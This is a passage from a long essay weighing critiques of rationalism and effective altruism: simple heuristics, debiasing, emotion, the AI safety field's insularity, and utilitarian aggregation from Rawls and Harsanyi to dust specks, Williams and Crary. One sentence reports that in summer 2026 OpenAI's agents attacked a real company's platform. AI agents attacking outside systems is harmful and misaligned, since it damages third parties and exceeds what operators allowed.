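Gigerenzer also objects more broadly that simple rules often do better than calculation. One of his favourite examples comes from finance. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of dividing money among investments in the best proportions. To use it with 50 investments, an investor has to estimate each one's average return, how much each return varies, and how every pair moves together, which makes 50 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,325 estimates. A simpler rule, which needs none of these estimates, is to put the same amount into each investment.

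In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared splitting money equally among assets with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of data, and found that none of the methods was consistently better. They calculated that an investor with 50 assets would need about 500 years of monthly data before the basic optimising method could be expected to outperform the equal split. With less data, errors in the estimates outweigh the gains from optimising.

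This result counts against the view that more calculation always helps, but it doesn't vindicate gut feeling, which may lead an investor to copy what a relative bought. DeMiguel and his colleagues also needed a great deal of calculation to find out when calculation doesn't help. Rationalists can accept the result and add the equal split to their techniques. Bayes' rule is still better than a doctor's guess when the numbers come from counting patients. But someone has to recognise which kind of problem she is facing, and that is closer to what Weizenbaum called judgement than to calculation.

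Several studies suggest that training can reduce bias, at least a little. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with a video or a computer game reduced several biases, and that some of the improvement remained two months later. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested 290 graduate students, who did not know that a business case in their course was part of a study. Students who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose an inferior solution that confirmed their first idea. In a large forecasting tournament, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning made people's forecasts of world events 6 to 11% more accurate.

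The evidence for the rationalists' own courses is thinner. The Center for Applied Rationality surveyed participants before its workshops and again about a year later, and reported that they had become happier and more effective. The survey had no comparison group, so some of them might have improved anyway. Critics fear that people who learn to distrust their intuitions become colder, or worse judges of character, but none of these studies tested this.

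### Feelings that fit the facts

Yudkowsky replied to the complaint about coldness early on, in *Feeling Rational* (April 2007). He could find no theorem of probability theory proving that he "should appear ice-cold and expressionless". *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a later post by another member, approvingly quotes this line and his test for whether an emotion is irrational. An emotion fails the test if it rests on a mistaken belief or on a careless way of forming beliefs. If a man stays calm as a hot iron approaches his face because he thinks the iron is cool, his calm is irrational. A widow's grief is rational by this test, because her husband really has died.

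Yudkowsky adds one restriction, that feelings should not change a person's beliefs about events they cannot affect. A woman waiting for a biopsy result may hope that the lump is harmless, but her hope is not evidence that it is.

Some in the community objected to Yudkowsky's test. The later post proposed judging emotions by whether they are useful. A reader who commented on *Feeling Rational* made a deeper objection. Citing neuroscientists such as Antonio Damasio, the reader called it "hopelessly naive" to think that people first work out how the world is and then have feelings about it. Damasio had described a patient with brain damage who had intact intelligence but flat emotions. Asked to pick one of two dates for his next appointment, the man listed reasons for and against each for almost half an hour. Emotions seem to help people decide what is worth thinking about, and Yudkowsky's test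 doesn't cover this.

Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, made the best-known reply in a 2011 talk called "The Straw Vulcan". LessWrong published a transcript under the title *Communicating rationality to the public*. Vulcans, such as Mr Spock, are the aliens in *Star Trek* who suppress their emotions. A Straw Vulcan is a supposedly rational character whom a scriptwriter sets up to fail so that emotion can win. Galef said such characters behave irrationally. They expect everyone else to be logical, refuse to act until they have all the information, never trust intuition, have no emotions, and value only what they can quantify, such as money or efficiency.

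Her argument works well against the scriptwriters. If Spock were rational, he would stop predicting that frightened people will behave logically after they had repeatedly failed to. She also thinks people need emotions in order to have goals at all. Clearer Thinking (2015), a site that teaches better reasoning, recommended the talk to readers who think reason and emotion are opposites. But at least one person in her audience kept some of Spock's outlook, since the reader who wanted to measure beauty, love and joy was commenting on a summary of this talk.

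In *Generalized Hangriness*, the blogger johnswentworth still felt the need to explain that "rationalism" doesn't mean being like Spock. He compares the usual rationalist attitude to emotions with a sensible response to being "hangry", or angry because of hunger. A hangry man feels sure that his flatmate is being unbearable. He shouldn't believe this just because he feels it, but he shouldn't ignore the feeling either, because it is a sign that he needs to eat. The Center for Applied Rationality taught something similar. Its courses included Focusing, a psychotherapy method in which people attend to vague bodily feelings until they can say what is bothering them.

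The community has also produced a good deal of fiction. Yudkowsky titled four chapters of his Harry Potter story "Humanism". In them Harry faces the Dementors, creatures that drain people of happiness and in this version stand for death. Other wizards keep them away by thinking of a happy memory. Harry fails at this and succeeds only when he thinks of humans one day defeating death, so his spell depends on what he feels as well as what he believes.

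Rationalists also have rituals. Since 2011 they have held a winter gathering called the Secular Solstice, where they sing and listen to speeches while the lights are gradually dimmed and then brought back up. On 26 September many of them celebrate Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in 1983 when a computer reported that American missiles were on their way. Petrov could not be sure the report was false, but he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he also had a gut feeling, so he told his superiors it was a false alarm. His decision is a good example of the human judgement Weizenbaum defended, and a surprising one for people who supposedly worship calculation to celebrate.

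These texts and customs show that rationalists do not despise feeling, but they show much less about how people learn what to notice. The nurse visiting a village that officials once deceived has to learn of the deception from a historian or an old neighbour, because she cannot discover it by examining her own emotions.

### Members and their methods

Critics can make a better argument from the movements' make-up than from their texts. In LessWrong's surveys in the early 2010s, about a third of respondents did practical computing work, and only a few per cent worked in the humanities. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that effective altruists are mostly white men between 25 and 34. More than 90% have a degree, and a fifth attended one of the world's top 20 universities.

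Philosophy is better represented than the other humanities, and philosophers helped to found Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism. But they mostly practise analytic philosophy, which often reads more like mathematics than history. Members' academic backgrounds don't show what they read at home, and many programmers love novels, but those backgrounds may affect which experts members think to consult.

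Taillandier and colleagues drew on more than 200 interviews about tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, including many with scientists and officials outside the movement. They found that effective altruists were quite sceptical of their own figures. One said the large expected values behind longtermism were "kind of like magic numbers", and another had noticed people putting wider error bars on everything. Effective altruists also relied on intuition more than their reputation suggests. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after informal conversations with researchers and investors who had raised the alarm, and its staff thought neither expert surveys nor extrapolation could reliably predict breakthroughs.

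So these people do use judgement, but much of it is their own. One interviewee said that none of the main advocates for the movement's causes had an academic or professional background in those causes, and that "everybody is self-taught". He thought they had largely made up for this. Another wondered how far a smart person can get by reading before needing "actual expertise".

The best-known study of this habit is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They asked how people in AI safety form a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they started with the people and projects that received grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund in 2022. They then analysed web forums and careers advice, forecasts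 about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into a single community, and that recruiting members and producing research reinforced each other. They illustrated this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discusses it on the forums. She then takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading the forums' papers on how to make the models safer. On the podcast, Ahmed added that members often post research without peer review and build on one another's work very quickly. Most of the people her team looked at had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics.

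The study describes how the community holds together, but it has no comparison group. Economists also recruit students, share a reading list and cite their friends, and the researchers chose not to examine the rival field of AI ethics. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed the editors of the journal issue that published the study, who explained that the issue's contributors, including Torres, had reviewed one another's papers. The editors said they did this because earlier reviewers had discouraged authors from writing about power, but this unusual arrangement is still awkward for a study of insularity.

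A close-knit group can also be right. Ahmed regarded talk of AI killing everyone as speculative hype, but people in AI safety had long warned that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company's platform, though this was far from an extinction.

Some insiders accept part of the criticism. Experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named insularity and too much reliance on theoretical arguments among the field's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, AI safety researchers escaped the drawbacks of universities but perhaps lost some of the benefits.

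Little of the evidence in AI safety research comes from people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 1% of them studied people and 0.8% used data from AI systems in actual use, while 93.8% relied on automated measurements. Very few of these papers will help researchers learn how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager. Automated measurements were less common in AI ethics, where 68.5% of 4,226 papers used them.

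Rationalism can't be the whole explanation for this. The preference for numbers seems to belong to computing in general, and rationalists share it. Almost all the safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning and language processing, where automated tests are normal whatever researchers believe. People in AI ethics feel the same pressure. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) draws on 75 interviews with technologists, including researchers, artists and activists. It reports that work using automation and numbers had gained some legitimacy, unlike work based on lived experience.

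### History without institutions

A reader trained in the humanities may also object to how these movements use the past. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) examines a historical argument in MacAskill's book on longtermism. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. He thinks our age resembles the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when many philosophies competed before the culture settled. He fears that advanced AI could lock in one set of values for millions of years.

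Schliesser, a philosopher, points out that historians also call that time the Warring States period, and that China had many schools of thought when it had no single empire. He argues that anyone who wants to keep values diverse should therefore study the practices and institutions that prevent empires. Schliesser calls MacAskill "thoroughly uninterested" in how institutions sustain such diversity, and says MacAskill treats technology as the cause that decides everything. He also complains that longtermists have appointed themselves humanity's lawmakers without anyone's consent.

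Schliesser finds the same gap in MacAskill's economics. MacAskill worries that growth will stall as shrinking populations leave fewer researchers, and compares the future world to one in which only Switzerland produces new technology. Schliesser asks why neither MacAskill nor the economist he relies on considers educating much of the world to Swiss standards. He also notes that the economist expressly said his results were "not a forecast".

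"Thoroughly uninterested" is too strong. Schliesser concedes in a footnote that MacAskill mentions the importance of institutional design on one page, but says it plays no role in the argument. MacAskill's book also has a long discussion of how campaigners ended slavery, which is political history. But Schliesser's objection about China is a good one, because it changes the practical advice. A reader persuaded by Schliesser will want not only to make AI safe, as MacAskill advises, but also to stop any one government or company from controlling it. MacAskill has since moved in this direction. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he urged the movement to take on more causes, including the danger that AI will help a few people concentrate power.

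### The postrationalists

Some of the most interesting criticism comes from postrationalists, who have usually spent time in or near the rationalist community. They have come to think that explicit reasoning misses something, which they look for in meditation, ritual, myth or practical skill. Rao recalls that in 2014 Scott Alexander drew a map of the blogs around his own and put Rao's blog, Ribbonfarm, in a corner labelled "postrationalist". That corner then became known as a place for people who had "outgrown" rationalism or had interests beyond it.

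David Chapman, another writer often called a postrationalist, likes an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A thirsty man asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and his friend says yes, in the cells of the aubergine. The friend's belief is true, and he would be right to be 99% sure of it. But he has misunderstood what counts as water for someone who wants a drink, and no further evidence about the refrigerator would correct him.

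In his September 2026 essay, Rao accuses effective altruists and rationalists of making this kind of mistake on a large scale. He says they are good at doubting claims within a model, such as by lowering a credence from 80% to 60%, but bad at doubting the model itself. Doubting the model might mean admitting that another culture or discipline, or someone with practical knowledge, sees something their framework cannot represent. On his account, their probabilities and confidence intervals can look like modesty even though they never question what they count as valuable or who is entitled to set the priorities. He also mentions the rationalist custom of labelling essays with an "epistemic status", which a friend of his parodied as "clown on fire, jumping out of an airplane".

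The interviews by Taillandier and colleagues count against the strongest version of this claim, since someone who talks of "magic numbers" is doubting the model itself. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is more favourable to Rao. It examines ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' goals compatible with human values. Nine discussed their own limitations in earnest, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Ten papers rated by one person are weak evidence about the whole field, but they suggest that researchers can be sincere about their uncertainty and still do little to open their work to outside testing.

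Defenders could answer that they also have a method for handling doubt about which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose that people assign probabilities to rival moral theories. Someone might give 60% to utilitarianism and 40% to a theory of rights, and let both influence what she does. Yudkowsky has long insisted on the complexity of value, the idea that no simple formula captures what people care about.

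Rao would probably reply that the 60% and the 40% cover only the theories the funder has already thought of and put in philosophical terms. The villagers' sense of what they owe their dead may not be on her list. He thinks that effective altruists look for a better analysis when goods are hard to compare, but that they should instead limit what they use analysis to decide. The funder has to allocate her money before this is resolved, but she can consult the villagers before she sets the percentages.

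## Does adding up welfare lose sight of the individual person?

Total utilitarians add up wellbeing across people, so they let one person's gain make up for another's loss. Everyone weighs gains against losses within their own life. A woman with toothache sits through an hour of drilling to avoid a month of pain, and she is better off for it. If an hour of drilling in a stranger's healthy tooth would somehow cure hers instead, the totals would be the same, but the stranger would get nothing in return. Critics say that people who think in totals overlook this difference.

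### Rawls on the separateness of persons

The American philosopher John Rawls made this complaint famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought people most naturally arrive at utilitarianism by planning for a whole society the way a sensible person plans her own life. Utilitarians imagine an impartial spectator who feels everybody's desires as if they were his own and satisfies as many as he can, giving more weight to the stronger ones. The spectator treats many people as one, so Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

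Such a spectator has no objection in principle to taking freedom from a few people if many others gain enough. He also has to count pleasures that most of us would ignore, such as the enjoyment some people might take in seeing others with less liberty than themselves. Utilitarians reply that societies do better in the long run when they respect people's rights strictly, so a wise utilitarian would hardly ever violate them. Rawls grants that utilitarians can explain our sense of justice this way, but only as "a socially useful illusion". On their account, a slave's claim to freedom depends on whether granting it increases total welfare.

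Rawls proposed a different test, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. He argued that they would refuse to accept worse lives for some merely so that others could gain more. Instead, he thought, they would insist on equal basic rights and allow inequalities only if these benefited everyone, the worst off in particular. For example, suppose three people in one society have wellbeing levels of 10, 10 and 1, while three people in another all have 6. A total utilitarian prefers the first society because its total is 21 rather than 18, but someone who might turn out to be the person at 1 could well prefer the second.

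She might also turn out to be one of the lucky two. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar test in 1953, in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. He thought a rational person would then pick the society with the higher average welfare, which here is the first, at 7 compared with 6 in the second. So the veil does not by itself refute utilitarianism, because the result depends on whether people should gamble with the only life they have.

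### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published another argument in 1955 that doesn't rely on a veil of ignorance. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) think his case for adding up welfare may be the most important work in twentieth-century ethics. The 1955 theorem has three conditions.

- What is good for each person follows expected utility. This means we can give every outcome a number for her, so that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected value.
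- What is good overall follows expected utility too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex-ante Pareto principle, because it concerns people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out.

Harsanyi proved from these conditions that one option is better overall than another exactly when its sum of people's numbers is higher, provided each person's scale has a suitable unit.

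Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the proof with an example about fruit. Suppose Ann and Ben both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 for each of them and a coconut scores 0. For Ann, an apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so an apple scores 0.6 for her. By the same method, a strawberry scores 0.8 for Ben.

Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings Ann her apple and Ben his strawberry, while tails brings both of them coconuts. In the second, heads brings Ann her apple and Ben a coconut, while tails brings Ann a coconut and Ben his strawberry. Each of them has a 50% chance of the better fruit in either toss, so the Pareto principle makes the two tosses equally good overall. If overall goodness follows expected utility, a toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. Counting two coconuts as 0, we get:

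value of (apple, strawberry) = value of (apple, coconut) + value of (coconut, strawberry)

So the value of pleasing both people is the sum of the values of pleasing Ann alone and Ben alone. If pleasing either one alone is worth half as much as pleasing both, the total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. Harsanyi's conditions do not require the two values to be equal, though, so counting Ann and Ben equally takes a further argument.

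Egalitarians can object to the Pareto principle. The first toss leaves Ann and Ben equally well off however the coin lands, while the second always leaves one worse off than the other. Someone who cares about how equally people end up will prefer the first. But if the second toss also gave each of them a grape, Ann and Ben would both prefer it, and an egalitarian who still insisted on the first would be overruling them both for the sake of fairness between them.

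The economist Peter Diamond objected instead to the condition on overall goodness. If a hospital has one kidney and giving it to Ann would be as good as giving it to Ben, expected utility implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts Harsanyi's reply that people who act for others must follow "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. The economist Amartya Sen answered that he didn't believe a higher standard meant accepting this condition.

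Harsanyi does take account of individuals, since his Pareto principle makes overall goodness depend only on what is good for each of them. But he also requires a society's ranking to have the same structure as one person's, and Rawls saw no reason to expect this. Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions may still doubt that the numbers measure wellbeing. Ann's 0.6, for example, comes from comparing an apple with a gamble, so it may partly reflect how she should treat risk.

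### Taurek and Parfit on whether numbers count

In 1977 the American philosopher John Taurek went further than Rawls and denied that we should save the greater number. He imagined six people who would die without a certain drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance of living. He argued that each of the five stands to lose one life, just as David does, and that nobody stands to lose five. He also thought that David could keep the drug if he owned it, and he took this as a sign that the five deaths were not simply a worse outcome.

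Derek Parfit replied the following year that we can't infer how bad the outcomes are from the fact that a person may favour himself. Perhaps a woman may save her own arm instead of a stranger's life, but it doesn't follow that losing an arm is as bad as dying. He answered Taurek's main argument by saying that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

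Parfit's answer is persuasive, and it weakens the charge that people who count lives lose sight of individuals. If the choice is between saving David and saving one other person, a coin toss seems fair. If a second person joins the other side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, she can complain that her presence made no difference to what he did. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses a similar argument to explain why numbers matter without adding up people's welfare. But this argument works only when everyone stands to lose about the same amount, as Taurek's six patients do.

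### Torture and dust specks

In 2007, Yudkowsky asked readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog that preceded LessWrong, to choose between one person being tortured for fifty years and 3^^^3 people each getting a barely noticeable speck of dust in their eyes. He chose the torture. Written with ordinary exponents, 3^^^3 is a tower of more than 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

Yudkowsky's simple argument for choosing the torture is multiplication. If the torture is as bad as a thousand trillion specks, then any larger number of specks is worse, and 3^^^3 is unimaginably larger. A critic can reply that specks don't add up like that, so Yudkowsky also argued in small steps. In a later post he supposed that people would rather let one person suffer fifty years of torture than let a googol of people (1 followed by a hundred zeros) suffer it for one second less. Most of us would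 agree. The same choice can then be repeated, each time with another second taken off and the number of victims multiplied again. After about 1.6 billion steps the torture lasts a second or so, and further steps of the same kind lead through milder pains to the speck. Even then, the number of victims is far below 3^^^3.

To avoid his conclusion, a critic has to deny that enough small harms to separate people can always outweigh a great harm to one person. The several ways of denying this are all awkward.

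She can say that each extra speck counts for less than the one before. If the first counts as 1, the second as a half, the third as a quarter, and so on, the total never reaches 2, however many people there are. But this is a strange way to respect individuals, since the fiftieth person's speck would hardly matter merely because 49 others have specks too.

She can say that one step in the chain fails, because some pain is so bad that no number of slightly milder pains could be worse. Then she has to explain why a tiny difference in severity matters so much at that step and nowhere else.

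She can instead adopt limited aggregation, the view that we may add up harms only when each is large enough to be relevant compared with the worst harm at stake. A thousand broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of dust specks could. Rüger (2020) proposes a version meant to avoid the objections to earlier ones. She can then accept every small step in Yudkowsky's chain and still reject the conclusion. This would commit her to saying that A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z, but that Z is better than A.

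Yudkowsky can also argue from the Pareto principle. Suppose a lottery will choose the victim, so that each person faces either a certain speck or a one-in-3^^^3 chance of torture. People accept a higher chance of agony every time they drive to buy a newspaper, so the lottery seems better for everyone. A critic who would still choose the specks must care about how people end up as well as their chances, like the egalitarian in the case of Ann and Ben.

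Effective altruists seldom face a case this extreme. Much of their work on malaria compares deaths with other deaths, and even limited aggregation allows harms of equal severity to be added up. The dispute matters more when they compare different illnesses. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), Alice Crary gives the example of choosing between sparing ten people AIDS and a hundred people severe arthritis. Someone who adds up harms without limit will favour the people with arthritis if there are enough of them, while someone who limits aggregation must first decide whether arthritis is bad enough to count against AIDS.

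### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Defenders of counting say that large groups fare much worse when people rely on feeling. Their favourite evidence is an early-1990s survey by William Desvousges and his colleagues. Migrating birds were drowning in ponds of waste oil, and the researchers asked people how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group was told that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average they offered about $80, $78 and $88, which is 4 cents a bird in the first group and about a twentieth of a cent in the third.

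Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people pictured a single exhausted bird, its feathers black with oil, and chose how much to pay based on how that picture made them feel, whatever the number of birds. The survey is somewhat weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the researchers also told people what share of the bird population was at risk, which was much less than 1% in the first group and only about 2% in the third. Someone who cared more about the species than about each bird could reasonably have seen all three problems as small. But many other experiments have also found scope neglect, including some involving human lives.

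In his 2014 essay *On Caring*, Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noticed that he didn't feel a thousand times worse about a thousand oiled birds than about one, and concluded that his feelings couldn't go that high. He multiplies instead, because he thinks no human being is able to feel concern on that scale. If one bird is worth a few minutes of his time, then so is the next, and soon the birds would take up more time than he has.

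This is a good answer to people who think counting is cold, and it fits what we know of some extreme altruists. *Moral Renegades* (Simpson, 2016) reviews Larissa MacFarquhar's book of portraits of people who devoted their lives to strangers. One family ran a colony in the Indian jungle where people with leprosy earned their own living. Julia Wise has given away a large part of her income since childhood, which has put some strain on her relationships. Simpson finds it inaccurate and unfair to call such people "devoid of real life and feeling". Some did struggle, including a couple who adopted 22 children and came close to breaking down when they could not keep all of them safe. But few of MacFarquhar's subjects chose whom to help by calculation, so they are better evidence about devotion to strangers than about counting.

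The bird survey doesn't support everything that defenders of adding up welfare draw from it. To fault people for offering $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, we need only believe that saving 200,000 is much better. Parfit would agree, and so would someone who accepts only limited aggregation. Every bird in the survey faced the same death, and nobody had to weigh one terrible harm against many slight ones. A reader can therefore learn from the survey to take numbers into account and still refuse to torture one person to spare many others a dust speck in the eye. The reader can also deny that the world would be better with more birds in it.

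### Bramble on people who don't exist yet

The philosopher Ben Bramble argues in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* (2023) that longtermists' basic aim is to fill the future with happy people. He thinks it is misleading that they often present their view as concern for future people, who will have hopes and pains just as we do. He asks us to suppose that an asteroid will destroy the Earth in 200 years. If longtermists only wanted to improve the lives of the trillions who would live after that, they could relax, because those people would never exist. Instead, they would try to stop the asteroid so that the trillions could exist. Bramble also quotes MacAskill's view that if people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is "twice as good".

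The asteroid would also kill everyone alive at the time, and longtermists care about them too. Some longtermists care mostly about how well future people will live. But Bramble is right that the enormous figures in longtermist arguments depend on counting the people who would never be born.

He thinks we should not count possible people. If a couple decide against having a child, he argues, nobody is worse off, because there is no child to miss out. He imagines a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that we could never meet them. In his view, someone who puts the wand down and goes back to her normal life has not done anything terrible. He also sees nothing to regret if the people of a distant utopia, having achieved everything they could, decide together to have no children and let humanity end.

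One of longtermists' two main arguments on the other side comes from Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Longtermists explain this by the future lives that extinction would prevent, while Bramble explains it by sadness. He thinks it is deeply sad when an old woman dies without friends or family and someone throws away her most precious things, but that this makes nothing worse. He thinks human extinction would be sad in the same way, because it would cut short a long effort to understand the world and make it fairer.

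The second argument is that it would plainly be bad to create someone whose whole life was agony, so it should be good to create someone happy. Many philosophers accept the first half and deny the second. Bramble prefers to treat the two cases alike, so he denies both. He says creating a miserable being isn't bad in itself, but that we are appalled by the character of anyone who would do it. This is hard to believe, because a decent person who refuses to create such a being is surely thinking of the being's pain.

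Bramble's own theory, future sentimentalism, has a similar weakness. He says we should protect humanity's future because we have good reason to be people who understand human history and are moved by it. Most people who wanted to stop an asteroid would be thinking about humanity, and would find it odd to hear that their reason was about their own emotional depth.

### Williams on integrity and love

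The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that utilitarians made a related mistake about love and conscience. He set out two cases in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart.

In the first case, George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. In the second case, Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, arrives in a small town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain says that if Jim shoots one villager himself, he will let the others go. If Jim refuses, a soldier will kill all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

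Williams says a utilitarian will tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and will think both answers obvious. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* warns that it is a misunderstanding to read the cases as counterexamples, as many people do. Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong about George but probably right about Jim. He objected to how the utilitarian reaches these answers. A utilitarian holds Jim responsible for the deaths Pedro would cause in the same way as for a death he caused himself. She also treats George's opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among many, to be given up when doing so would increase the total. But George has built part of his life around that conviction. If he has to drop it whenever other people's plans change the totals, his actions no longer come from anything he believes in. Williams called this an attack on George's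 integrity, by which he meant something close to wholeness.

Utilitarians often answer that Jim would be squeamish and self-indulgent to refuse. Williams thought this reply assumed what it was supposed to prove. Anyone who makes it asks Jim to regard his horror as an unpleasant sensation, which counts for little beside nineteen lives. To Jim, the horror expresses his belief that it is wrong to kill an innocent man. He may decide the belief is mistaken here, but he can't find this out by measuring how bad he feels.

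Williams later made a similar argument about love, using the example of a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might say that in such a case a man may save his wife. Williams remarked that the wife might have hoped her husband's only thought would be that she was his wife. If he also had to check that saving her was permissible, he would have had "one thought too many".

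Utilitarians can reply that they don't want husbands to calculate. They have good reason to encourage people to love their families without calculating, because people who do so usually make the world happier. Williams doubted that a man could love his wife wholeheartedly while also believing that his love was justified only by its effects on total welfare. Some philosophers still defend utilitarianism against this integrity objection, including Venkatesh in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*.

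In ordinary life, the two attitudes seem to coexist more easily than Williams allowed. A nurse who would run into a fire for her own son can agree that she must not move him up the queue in her emergency department. She loves him no less at work, but she has taken on a job in which other people's sons have an equal claim. Williams accepted this kind of impartiality as one moral consideration among others, but he objected to judging all the others by it.

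Much of effective altruism resembles the nurse's job, since a donor choosing between two charities for strangers has no personal tie to the people either would help. MacAskill describes a harder case in *Doing Good Better*. He had visited a hospital in Ethiopia for women with childbirth injuries and met some of the patients. He decided that favouring their hospital for this reason would be arbitrary, because he would have felt just as strongly about other people if he had met them instead. Many readers will admire his fairness, and some will wonder whether meeting people should make so little difference.

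### Crary on what an outsider can see

Crary would object to the standpoint from which MacAskill judged. She thinks effective altruists dismiss Williams as self-indulgent because they misread him as wanting to keep his hands clean even if that meant doing wrong. Effective altruists try to judge from no particular standpoint, or from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". Drawing on Williams, Crary argues that people who do this lose the ability to recognise what matters.

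She draws on a group of women philosophers who studied and taught at Oxford around the Second World War, among them Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. They accepted that values could be real even if only people with the right sensibility could see them. For example, one colleague might joke about another's accent. A newcomer hears teasing, but someone who grew up in that town knows which families its schools used to turn away, and hears an insult. The insult is real, but the newcomer will not find it by recording how much distress each person reports.

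In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary applies the same argument to injustice. She says that people cannot understand racism, for instance, without knowing the history of the institutions that sustain it, and that those institutions hide the suffering they cause. For this reason, she thinks that it makes no sense to ask in the abstract whether more happy people would be better, and that longtermists' calculations about future populations therefore fail.

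This argument works against a funder who never asks local people anything, but it is weaker against counting itself. A historian who knows the town well may still want to know how many children its schools turned away, and she may need that number to convince a court. Insiders are also not always perceptive. Slaveholders lived for generations among the people they enslaved, and opponents who had never set foot on a plantation often saw the wrong more clearly. Crary needs some way to tell a developed sensibility from a prejudice, and the habit of asking "how would I judge this if I were someone else?" is one of the best available.

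Crary's most radical claim is that there is no such thing as doing "the most good". She follows Foot, who thought that concern for others' welfare is one part of morality, not an outside standard for judging the rest of it. Sometimes we should help people, and sometimes we should give them what we owe them. On Crary's view, an employer who pays back wages instead of sending the money to a cause where it would help people more has done what was best, and has not accepted a slightly worse result for the sake of justice.

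In an EA Forum discussion titled *Alice Crary’s philosophical-institutional critique of EA*, a reader asked why effective altruists couldn't include justice in what they maximise by adding justice times X to benevolence times Y. Crary would deny that any such weights exist, since the employer's debt doesn't shrink when a charity finds a cheaper way to save lives. But a minister who has to divide one budget between courts and clinics will still give some amount to each, whether or not she believes the weights exist.

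## Can different human goods be measured on one scale?

Philosophers call goods incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. Critics say effective altruists are wrong to rank a child's life, a corrected clubfoot and a doubled income on one scale, because no such scale exists. They say effective altruists forget that a minister can divide a budget between courts and clinics without measuring anything.

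Incommensurable goods can still be easy to compare. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang compares an apple pie with a lifetime achievement. No unit measures how much each adds to wellbeing, but the achievement plainly adds more. So a critic who claims that effective altruists can't rank their options needs an example of options that can't be ranked, because the lack of a common unit doesn't rule out ranking.

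### Two careers and a pay rise

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) discusses such a case, using an argument that the philosopher Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. A student has to choose between becoming a corporate lawyer and a philosopher. She knows a lot about both careers, and after long thought judges that neither would be better for her overall.

The two careers aren't equally good either. Suppose the law firm adds $1,000 to the salary. The legal career is now clearly better than it was. If it had been exactly as good as philosophy before the raise, it would now be better than philosophy, and she should go to law school. But she still thinks neither career is better, so the original two can't have been equal. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument.

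Anyone who accepts the student's judgements has to give up the idea that each career has a single score. If philosophy scored 70, the legal career would have to score more than 70, less than 70 or exactly 70, and if it scored exactly 70, any pay rise would put it ahead.

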